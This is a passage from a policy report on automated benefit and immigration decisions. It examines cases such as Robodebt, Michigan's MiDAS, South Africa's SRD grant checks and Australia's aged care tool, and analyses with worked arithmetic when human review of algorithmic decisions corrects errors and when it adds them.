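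There is less evidence about suspicion. In Britain, officers saw each visa applicant's colour rating, but in Canada, according to IRCC's impact assessment, officers don't see the tool's rules or its analysis. IRCC also teaches them that a file without automatic approval doesn't necessarily deserve refusal. These precautions are useful, but an officer who has to assess someone's eligibility can usually work out that software didn't approve it.

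Removing the easy cases also changes the mix of applications officers see. Suppose 850 of 1,000 applicants qualify, and software approves 340 of them. Officers get the remaining 660, of whom 150 don't qualify. The share of unqualified applicants officers see has risen from 15% to 23%, although the applicant pool is the same. An officer who didn't know the reason might conclude that applicants had become less honest and start to read borderline files more harshly. IRCC could reduce this risk by sending officers some of the easy applications unmarked, and by comparing how often they refuse similar borderline applicants before and after it introduces a tool.

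## What has happened when machines refused, cut or reclaimed benefits?

Canada lets software approve some applications but leaves refusals to officers. Other governments have let software refuse benefits, set them too low or demand repayment. The table outlines four cases. Two are from Australia, which introduced the second of these systems after a royal commission had condemned the first.

| System | What software did without a person | People affected | Time to correction |
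|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | calculated debts and demanded repayment | about 433,000 | about three years from the first public outcry to the end of the practice |
| MiDAS, Michigan | found people guilty of fraud and penalised them | about 34,000 wrongly accused | about two years to stop, ten to a court-approved settlement |
| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa | refused applications | possibly millions | uncorrected in November 2026, 22 months after a court ruling |
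| Integrated Assessment Tool, Australia | set the level of funding for home care | unknown | uncorrected in November 2026, a year after launch |

These four cases show how this kind of automation fails but not how often, because all of them went before a court or an official investigator.

### Robodebt

People on unemployment benefit in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, and the welfare agency, Centrelink, reduces their payment if they earn too much. The tax office records what employers paid them over the year. From 2015 the government compared the two sets of records in a scheme the public came to call Robodebt. If the records differed and the claimant didn't explain why, software divided the annual earnings evenly between fortnights and calculated a debt.

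Suppose a shop worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, and averaging spreads that over all 26 fortnights.

| | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| What she earned per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
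| What averaging assumes she earned | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit claimed | none | full rate |

She now appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefit. Under a simplified version of the real rules, claimants lose 50 cents for every dollar they earn above A$100 a fortnight. The software would then calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, a false debt of A$2,600. The government often added a 10% recovery fee. The tax record and the arithmetic are both right, but the debt is based on the mistaken assumption that she earned the same amount all year, which is seldom true of people who move in and out of work.

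Officers had long treated a mismatch between the records as a reason to ask questions, which was reasonable. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the averaged figure, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years before. Automating the selection of cases was defensible, but the government then used the same weak evidence to determine debts. It also increased the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

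Independent tribunals could overturn a debt, but few claimants reached them. Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) report in *Automated States* that external review corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. They add that the government "gamed" this review. When it lost, it could accept the result for that one person and avoid an appeal that might have set a public precedent for everyone else.

News outlets reported many complaints around the end of 2016. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before conceding a test case, and promised refunds in May 2020. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.8 billion. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and a further A$475 million in 2025. The judge who approved the first settlement called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" that senior officials and the minister should have noticed.

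The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging would need a change in the law, but ministers approved the scheme without one. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme in early 2017, when its unfairness was already clear. It also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after learning of their debts. The government had justified Robodebt as a way to save money, but after refunds the scheme cost more than it recovered.

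### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to replace an ageing computer system, catch more fraud and employ fewer people. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and one of its methods was a form of averaging. If a man earned $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost his job, the software could spread his $6,500 over all 13 weeks. He would then seem to have earned $500 a week in weeks when he had reported no income.

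MiDAS then sent him a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that former claimants no longer checked. If he didn't answer within about ten days, or chose certain answers, the software found that he had committed fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a missed deadline isn't evidence of what someone intended when he filled in a form a year earlier.

The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Someone MiDAS accused of fraudulently taking $2,000 could owe $10,000 in repayment and penalty, plus 12% interest. The agency collected these debts by taking part of people's wages and seizing their tax refunds, so some people first learned of the accusation when the agency took their money.

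The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015, and a federal lawsuit later led it to re-examine old cases. The first batch of about 22,000 had an error rate of 93%. The completed review gave these results:

| | Software alone | Some human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that were wrong | 85% | 44% |
| Wrong findings | about 34,200 | about 9,900 |

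Some people wrongly found to have committed fraud still owed money, because they had made an honest mistake and received too much. The two columns may also contain different kinds of cases, so the gap between them only roughly measures what staff contributed. Even in the cases where staff were involved, the agency wrongly accused almost half of the people.

Repayment took much longer than the review. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state in court for violating their constitutional right to a fair process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. By then, someone whose wages the agency had taken in early 2014 had waited about ten years.

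### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. It pays R370 a month (about US$23). *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports about eight million recipients. People have to apply online. Software checks their details against government databases, including those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, then checks how much money has gone into their bank account that month and refuses anyone who received more than R624.

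Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to pay for their mother's medicine. The software counts the R700 as income and rejects her application. She can appeal, but only online, and the regulations forbid her to submit any evidence that she left out of her application. She therefore can't send the appeal tribunal her brother's explanation, which is the evidence it would need.

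The databases were also out of date, so they could show people as employed or insured long after they had lost their jobs. According to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*, 2.1 million of the first 3.3 million rejections came from the unemployment insurance database. The grants agency later said that up to 85% of those, or nearly 1.8 million, may have been wrong. That would be more than half of everyone it had rejected. Researchers estimated in 2021 that the checks falsely rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million. This estimate is rough because it rests partly on conversations with officials about how old the data was.

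In April 2022 the government made applications online-only, cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and let the bank check override a database when the two conflicted. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The lower limit caused much of that drop, so the software's mistakes can't explain all of it. The government raised the limit to R624 a few months later.

Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations in court. The National Treasury replied that a grant on this scale needs strong protection against fraud, that no other method proves a person's income as reliably as checking their bank account, and that a wider appeal process could correct wrongful exclusions. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court accepted that public money needs safeguards and found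 nothing wrong with asking applicants what money they had received.

But Judge Twala found the database checks unreasonable because everyone involved accepted that the data was unreliable, and he said the government, not the applicants, had to keep the records current. He also held that the "fully automated" bank check violated the rights to equality and social security because it ignored what a deposit was for. He ruled that income means regular money from work or investments, so the brother's R700 would not count. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

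The judge also found that the government kept using the checks to reduce the number of recipients. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but budgeted for only 10.5 million. If the judge was right, better software would not have been enough, because an accurate check would have approved more people than the government was willing to pay for.

The Treasury's point about scale does rule out the simplest remedy, which is to have an official review every refusal. In March 2023 the agency turned down about 5.7 million of 14 million applications. At ten minutes for each refusal, the reviews would take about 6,300 people a month of full-time work, and the agency repeats its checks regularly. It would need less staff time if it used the bank check to approve people but not to refuse them. It could use software to ask everyone else what the deposit was for, accept ordinary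 answers under a modest limit, and pass the rest to staff. Some people would lie, so the agency would have to check a sample.

The government appealed, so the ruling hasn't yet changed how the grant works. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the judges asked whether the government's kiosks did enough for people without phones, internet access or digital skills. Campaigners believe that online-only applications exclude about 14% of eligible people, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

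The court had still not given its judgment on 25 November. The Treasury told it that compliance could cost up to R139 billion a year. According to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* (2026), the October budget statement gave a much lower estimate, a rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion. Both estimates cover far more than repairing the checks, because the ruling also concerns the size of the grant and the income limit.

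### Australia's aged care tool

Australia pays for help that lets older people stay in their own homes, such as nursing, cleaning and physiotherapy. Since November 2025, the government has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much each person gets. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns the person one of eight funding levels, from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year, and another sets their priority in the queue. The assessor can't change either result.

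This reverses the usual arrangement, in which software prepares the evidence and an official decides. Suppose an assessor sees that a man has left a pan burning on the stove, but the tool has no suitable question about it. She may be sure he needs more help than the algorithm has given him, but the law gives her no power to act on that. She could exaggerate another answer to get him a higher level. Bednarz and Zalnieriute describe something similar in Ontario, where welfare caseworkers found complicated ways around their software to regain some discretion. Such workarounds help individual clients but corrupt the data the department would need to improve the tool.

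Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* calculates that being assessed one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The article also notes that the tool combines 11 tests, each with its own error rate. If each test were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. Many small errors would leave the level unchanged or cancel each other out, so fewer than 43% of people should get the wrong level, but nobody has published the real figure.

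The department says that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. Assessors who could choose any level might differ as widely as the American judges who decide disability claims, so this is a good reason for a common scale, but not for banning overrides. The department could require reasons for overrides, check a sample of them, and compare how often each assessor makes them. Frequent overrides for the same reason would also show where the rules are wrong.

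About 800 people had asked for a review of their automated aged care assessments by April 2026, when Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began an investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation and called for human oversight in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). The number of requests is a poor guide to the number of errors, because many people in their eighties won't challenge a score when they can't see how it was reached.

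The Ombudsman reported on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the main findings:

- The department had administered the system unreasonably.
- It had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt commission, one on explaining automated decisions and letting people seek review, the other on having a body to audit them.
- The department cited 22,000 trials and more than 200,000 completed assessments in the tool's defence, but the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law.

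The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, said a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. His report is strong evidence about how the department ran the system, but weak evidence about how many people got the wrong level, because his office didn't test whether the results were clinically correct.

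He recommended a law that would let the official who signs the decision replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The government has instead promised a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027 and an independent review in the first half of that year. The review route may be too narrow for the man with the burning pan, because his case isn't exceptional if the tool underrates everyone whose main problem is forgetfulness.

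According to HelloCare (2026), opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill that would restore assessors' discretion, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment. The campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says that the Senate has passed a bill to put people back in charge but that the government is blocking it in the lower house. In November a Senate committee also called on the government to change the law immediately to allow human overrides, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

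### Why simple rules were enough to do this

The first three systems ran mainly on fixed rules and data matching. So does the fourth, which the national auditor's *Aged care single assessment system* describes as a "rules-based algorithm". A ban on machine learning in benefit decisions, which a government might adopt with the Dutch childcare affair in mind, would not have stopped any of these four systems.

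People often prefer fixed rules because anyone can trace the result. Robodebt's rule was so simple that a claimant with a calculator could find the flaw, and the government's own lawyers had warned about it before the first letter went out. Transparency helps only if someone with the power to stop the system acts on the flaws it reveals. The aged care tool may be harder to correct than Robodebt was, because its results may be harder to check. The department published information about its classification algorithm in October 2026, but the Ombudsman wasn't sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

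Fixed rules have one advantage after a failure. Averaging was wrong for the same reason in every case, so one test case undermined all the debts, and the government could identify the people it owed by searching for debts based on averaging. Finding everyone harmed by thousands of officials who had each made different mistakes would be much harder.

The agencies also had little financial reason to look for the errors. A wrongful refusal appears in the accounts as money saved, and a false debt appears as money recovered, whereas an agency that pays someone by mistake can expect auditors to notice. In South Africa, the Treasury cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion after approvals fell, although the government itself estimated that far more people were eligible. One remedy would be to publish claimants' losses from wrongful refusals alongside the agency's savings.

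### Carrying out a decision without a person

A wrong determination causes most of its harm when a person or program carries it out. The South African court found that between 10% and 15% of approved applicants weren't being paid each month. The grants agency blamed early technical faults and applicants who hadn't supplied correct bank details or telephone numbers. These people had passed every check, so requiring a person to approve each refusal wouldn't have helped them.

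In Australia and Michigan, the problem was that the machines carried out decisions too efficiently. Suppose an agency's software issues 10,000 debts a week, and it takes eight weeks for enough complaints to arrive for managers to recognise a fault. If collection starts immediately, the agency will have started taking money from 80,000 people by then. If it waits 12 weeks before collecting, it can cancel all 80,000 debts before anyone has paid, except those who paid early out of fear. The state loses little money by waiting to collect real debts, because it can still collect from most debtors three months later.

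The same delay would harm someone who needs the payment to buy food. Execution is therefore safer to automate when the software starts or continues a payment than when it stops one or takes money back. An agency shouldn't stop a payment because someone didn't reply, as the Dutch benefits office did, especially when it sent the notice to an unused online account.

A person at this stage needs something useful to check. Approving 500 wage deductions in a morning adds very little. An officer could probably have found the averaging problem within a day by reviewing the first 100 cases under the new rule before the agency applied it to anyone else.

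### Adverse automation that works

Software also imposes burdens on people without causing a scandal. In Britain, the tax authority automatically charges people £100 if they file their tax return late. The deadline is the same for everyone, the authority's records show when the return arrived, and no one has to judge whether the taxpayer meant to be late. Anyone with a reasonable excuse, such as a stay in hospital, can appeal with evidence and have the penalty cancelled. The penalty can still cause hardship, because £100 is a lot for someone who earns too little to owe any tax.

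Automation has also worked well in some welfare agencies. Bednarz and Zalnieriute write that Centrelink's earlier automation made it much more efficient and protected against serious errors while the agency was losing experienced staff. They also contrast Robodebt with the Swedish student aid programme, which also had to deal with income that varies over the year. Swedish case officers explained the figures to students and gave them an immediate chance to correct wrong information. Australia explained its calculations poorly and left people to work out for themselves why the annual figure was misleading.

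Gaffley, a legal scholar, similarly says in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions aren't inherently unlawful, but that governments have to monitor them against constitutional requirements. The British late-filing penalty and Robodebt are both automatic and adverse, but the penalty rests on a fact that the authority knows directly, while Robodebt relied on an inference. A late filer also risks only a limited sum at first and can explain herself with new evidence. A South African applicant whose grant is her only income has much more at stake and, under the current rules, can't offer new evidence to explain herself.

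### The Emirates' plan for AI agents

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to run half of its government services on AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out a series of steps with little supervision. A single agent could read an applicant's documents, look up the records, decide, and send the money or the refusal.

The target is based on the number of services, which is a poor measure of risk. Renewing a driving licence and cancelling a residence permit could each count as one service, but wrongly cancelling a permit could leave someone without their home and job. The government could automate half of its services without letting an agent make any adverse decisions, or it could reach the same figure by starting with fines and cancellations.

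Agents could avoid some of the older systems' failures. An agent could ask the shop worker when she earned the A$13,000, or ask the South African applicant what the R700 was for, in her own language and at any hour. But an agent's mistakes might also vary from one case to the next, so a single test case would be less likely to expose them all, and the government couldn't find everyone affected by searching for one faulty rule. The government would need a record of what the agent read, asked and did in each case, and someone would have to examine a sample of those records before the agent was allowed to cut or reclaim benefits.

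## Does human review correct the machine's errors?

Governments that automate part of a decision usually promise that a person will check the result. That person may catch the machine's errors, but may also turn correct results into wrong ones.

A reviewer who rarely changes a correct result can still add more errors than she removes. Suppose software handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. A reviewer who catches half of them corrects 250. If she also wrongly changes 2% of the 9,500 correct results, she adds 190 errors, so the total falls only to 440. If she wrongly changes 3%, she adds 285, and the total rises to 535.

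Review reduces the number of errors only when:

c × e > s × (1 − e)

Here e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and s is the share of correct results that she spoils. If she always catches half of the errors, the limits are:

| Machine's error rate | Errors caught in 10,000 cases | Share of correct results she can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
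| 10% | 500 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 250 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5% |

Reviewers have to be more careful as the machine becomes more accurate, but they will probably also find this harder, because it is difficult to stay alert when 99 files in 100 are fine.

Which results she reviews also matters. Suppose the software refused 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants, 300 of them wrongly, and approved the other 8,000, 200 of them wrongly.

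| | Refusals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Errors caught (half) | 150 | 100 |
| Correct results spoiled (2%) | 34 | 156 |
| Effect on the number of errors | 116 fewer | 56 more |

If the reviewer checks only the refusals, she does a fifth of the work and removes almost twice as many errors as if she checked everything. Her mistakes also harm applicants less, because they give visas to people who don't qualify rather than taking them from people who do. This is another argument for Canada's rule that software may approve but not refuse, as long as a wrong approval doesn't endanger anyone else.

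### Green's argument against relying on oversight

All of this depends on how good reviewers are, which governments rarely check. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government software. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all 41 assume people can oversee the software effectively, and that most of the evidence suggests people can't.

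An agency typically buys software because it predicts better than its staff do, and then asks the same staff to judge its predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one unaided. People reject good advice and accept bad advice, and the usual remedies don't reliably help. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias (accepting a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it) but doesn't eliminate it. London police officers who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were.

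His second objection is that a promise of oversight makes it easier to introduce a bad system. Critics who worry about errors are told that a human reviewer will catch them, and the reviewer is blamed for any that get through. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined those involved. Yet he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies that supplied it had made the more important decision to use it at all.

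Courts can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so.

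Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. An agency would first check whether the use crosses a red line, such as violating fundamental rights in a way that better accuracy would not fix. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
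|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | people decide; software helps only if research shows a benefit | people decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | software mainly or entirely decides | people decide; software helps only if research shows a benefit |

If an agency wants officials to work with software, it must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests that developers start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then test the officials who would use the system. The agency would publish its justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. His model is a law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how officials used the system.

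This order is better than the usual one, in which a department launches a tool and evaluates it later. But public approval protects immigrants less well, because most people who apply for visas or face deportation can't vote. A council that wants fewer foreigners might approve a tool that wrongly refuses them. Immigrants' protection would have to come mostly from red lines, and legislators would have to write those before anyone proposed a popular tool.

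The requirement for evidence would also rule out many asylum tools, since governments seldom learn which refusals were wrong. Green would probably accept that result, which seems right for software that recommends outcomes. But the requirement may be too strict for a tool that only finds the relevant page of a country report.

### What happens when officials get a wrong score

One of the best real-world tests of human review happened by accident, and its results are more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a child welfare hotline decide whether to have the family investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the children will end up in care or that someone will call about them again. If the predicted risk of care was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and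 a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

The county later found that a fault had fed the tool some wrong information, so workers had seen wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done, using 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

The tool influenced which cases the workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it was introduced, but among cases that qualified for the "mandatory" label under the corrected scores, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

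The hotline workers didn't follow the tool blindly, however. They investigated 66% of all cases it labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They did even better when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the hotline workers had picked out the right families.

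The 57% still means that workers investigated most of the families the tool had labelled by mistake. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, because the corrected score is only an estimate and can be wrong about a child. Because the faulty scores weren't assigned at random, the study can't establish why the workers did as well as they did. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it was partly because the workers had heard the call, could look up the correct facts in the county's database, and had learned the job before the tool existed.

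That last point should worry any department that plans to keep a tool for decades. The county's future workers will never have done the job without scores, so they may be worse at noticing a wrong one.

### Experiments on prejudice and effort

A Dutch experiment tested whether people follow software more readily than they follow human experts. It gave 605 members of the public a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Those who were told it came from an algorithm followed it no more often than those who were told it came from an expert. This doesn't show that people resist bad advice from software, since they may trust a mistaken expert just as much.

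A second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it happened whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm. If officials behave this way, human review would correct fewer of the machine's errors against negatively stereotyped minorities than against other groups.

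The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the effect may fade as officials forget the scandal.

More recent evidence from the private sector is less reassuring. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice about 55% of the time, whichever system it came from. They often rejected advice, but this did not prevent the discrimination. Using the fair system instead reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, which matters more in immigration decisions. EU Policy Lab (2025),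 a European Commission team that described the study, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five job candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. Names and memberships signalled the candidates' race. When simulated AI advice favoured one race, participants tended to favour it too.

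Small amounts of extra work also make people less likely to correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those who liked AI also corrected fewer. Caseworkers using the Home Office's IPIC tool had the same incentive to accept its recommendations, because they had to justify only their rejections.

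Language models add a less visible kind of influence. The same report mentions a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their text and their own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested. An officer who asks a model to draft a refusal to "see how it looks" might therefore become more convinced that refusal is right, although the software never recommended it.

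There is also some evidence from public officials. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to American food assistance, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. This condition matters because a caseworker who already knew which answers were accurate would have little need for the chatbot.

### Why some reviewers do better than others

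These results conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers faced different kinds of errors. In Allegheny County, the tool used incorrect data, and workers could look up the correct information. A reviewer is much less likely to catch a poor prediction made from correct data, because nobody can look up whether a particular man will miss his next court date. Human review is therefore more promising against factual errors, such as a mixed-up file or an old employment record like those that excluded South Africans from their grant, than against poor forecasts.

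Discrimination is even harder to spot in individual cases. If a system always ranks an Italian applicant above an equally good applicant of another nationality, each ranking looks reasonable, and the pattern is visible only across several hundred results. The bankers and recruiters in the European study may have failed partly because no single case contained the evidence. A department should look for this kind of error in its statistics rather than expect individual officers to find it.

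Reviewers' own preferences also help determine which errors they correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland, who sometimes received miscalculated sentence recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept recommendations that were too low but to discount ones that were too high. Green reports that judges in several other American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

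Studies that measure how often people follow a machine's advice can make human review look better or worse than it is. If the machine is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who rejects 2% of its advice may be much better than one who rejects 45%, even though the first appears passive and the second independent.

### US immigration detention

An agency can also change its officers' decisions by changing what the software recommends. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports people, uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. After an arrest, an officer enters facts such as the person's criminal record and family ties. The program rates how dangerous the person is and how likely they are to disappear, then recommends what to do with them. A supervisor can overrule the recommendation.

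The program could originally recommend release. In 2017 ICE removed that option, so the program could only recommend detention or leave the choice to a supervisor, even for people it rated as low risk.

In *Velesaca v. Decker*, a lawsuit over detention in the New York area, the court considered ICE's own figures. Officers there released about 47% of the people rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019. In 2020 a federal judge issued a preliminary order against what the detainees described as a blanket policy of refusing release, and required individual decisions.

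The change to the program may not have caused the whole drop. A new administration had ordered tougher enforcement that year, and officers may have been following their managers rather than the program. But officials had the power to release people the whole time, and they released very few once the agency wanted them detained.

Even before 2017, officers detained more than half of the people rated low risk. In some cases they may have had little choice, because American law requires detention for certain people. Officers also risk more by releasing someone than by detaining them. If a person they release commits a crime, the newspaper may name the officer, but few people will notice if an officer detains someone harmless.

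Agreement rates can be misleading. Officers would have agreed with the program 47% of the time if it had recommended release for every low-risk person before the change, and 97% of the time if it had recommended detention for all of them afterwards. An auditor who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the program had become much more reliable.

### Appeals after the decision

Governments sometimes review a decision only after it is made, and only if someone complains. Green objects that this leaves people who have already been harmed to find the error and ask for help, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

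The share of errors that appeals correct is the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them appeal, and 70% of those win. Appeals then correct 70 of the 1,000 errors. If better tribunals raised the success rate to 90%, appeals would correct 20 more errors. If simpler forms and free advice instead raised the share who appeal to 30%, appeals would correct 140 more. When few wrongly treated people appeal, helping more of them to do so is usually better than improving the tribunal.

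Real appeal rates can be below 10%, as in the Dutch benefits affair. A success rate, such as the roughly 40% for British asylum appeals, doesn't measure the agency's overall error rate, because people who appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't.

People who challenge decisions also tend to have more help. Ingrid Eagly and Steven Shafer studied more than a million American deportation cases decided between 2007 and 2012 and found that 37% of immigrants had a lawyer. Only 14% of those in detention had one, which made them less able to challenge the government's decisions.

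Appeals also take time, and the harm continues while people wait. A low-risk detainee in New York could ask an immigration judge to release him, but he might spend weeks in jail before the hearing and lose his job. An appeal protects people much better if the agency can't collect the debt or deport the person before a judge decides. When an agency refuses benefits, the equivalent is an interim payment, which costs more because the agency won't always get the money back.

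An agency could also automatically send the most serious refusals to a second official, so that nobody has to apply for a review. The second official should work from the original file, not from the first official's machine-written summary.

### What real review requires, and how to measure it

Reviewers need enough time to read the file. At ordinary reading speed, a 50-page interview transcript takes about an hour, so an officer who confirms the software's result after ten minutes hasn't read it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI and government, proposes random audits to find officials who approve recommendations too quickly to have checked them. To decide what counts as too quick, a department could time officers on similar files without the software, then publish the share of reviews that took less than half as long. An officer can leave a file open without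 reading it, so auditors should also ask some officers to explain a decision they made that morning.

Reviewers also need the authority to change the result, which assessors in Australia's aged care system lack. Formal authority may not be enough if disagreeing requires an officer to write two pages and find a manager. A department can measure this by comparing the minutes and approvals needed to accept a result with those needed to reject one, and by counting how often managers reverse officers' overrides. For the gravest decisions, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that officials should have to give their own reasons instead of just confirming or rejecting the output. Agreeing would then take about as much work as disagreeing.

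A third requirement is that reviewers have information that doesn't come from the software. The Allegheny workers had the phone call and the database. An asylum officer needs the full transcript and a chance to ask the applicant about anything unclear. She should also record a provisional decision before she sees the software's recommendation, which Green says can improve results in experiments. The department could then count how often officers changed a correct decision to follow a wrong recommendation, and how often a correct recommendation led them to change a wrong decision.

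The department needs cases with known answers to make that comparison. It could mix test files into officers' ordinary work. Some would contain a planted error, such as a summary that leaves out an arrest, and others would be files that several senior officers agree are correct. The files with planted errors give an estimate of c in the formula, and the correct files give an estimate of s.

A hundred planted errors are enough for a rough estimate of c, the share of machine errors that officers catch. If they catch 50, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Estimating s, the share of correct decisions that officers wrongly change, takes many more files. If they wrongly change 20 of 1,000 correct decisions, the true rate could be from about 1.3% to 3.1%. If the machine gets 5% of files wrong and officers catch half of those errors, review adds more errors than it removes once s exceeds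 2.6%, so the department still wouldn't know whether its reviewers were helping. To be reasonably sure, it would need about 4,000 correct files, which a large visa office could collect over a year but a small tribunal could not.

The last requirement is a record of every override. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that agencies should record what both people and software do at each step, so that others can examine a single decision as well as the whole process. For an override, the record should include what the software recommended, what the officer saw, what she decided and why. The agency should also record changes to the software, including who approved them. Such a record would have shown when ICE stopped its program from recommending release, even to someone who saw only one detainee's file. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that too much information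 can hide what matters, so a department shouldn't store everything.

The number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality, although some guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that the person's role is only nominal. In this section's opening example, the reviewer who spoils 2% of correct results overrides the software in 440 cases and is right in 57% of them. The reviewer who spoils 3% overrides it in 535 cases and is right in 47%. She looks more independent, but applicants would be better off without her because she introduces more errors than she corrects. A department should therefore re-examine a random sample of overrides and a sample of cases in which the officer agreed, and break down the results by nationality and by officer.

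## Where do laws draw the line?

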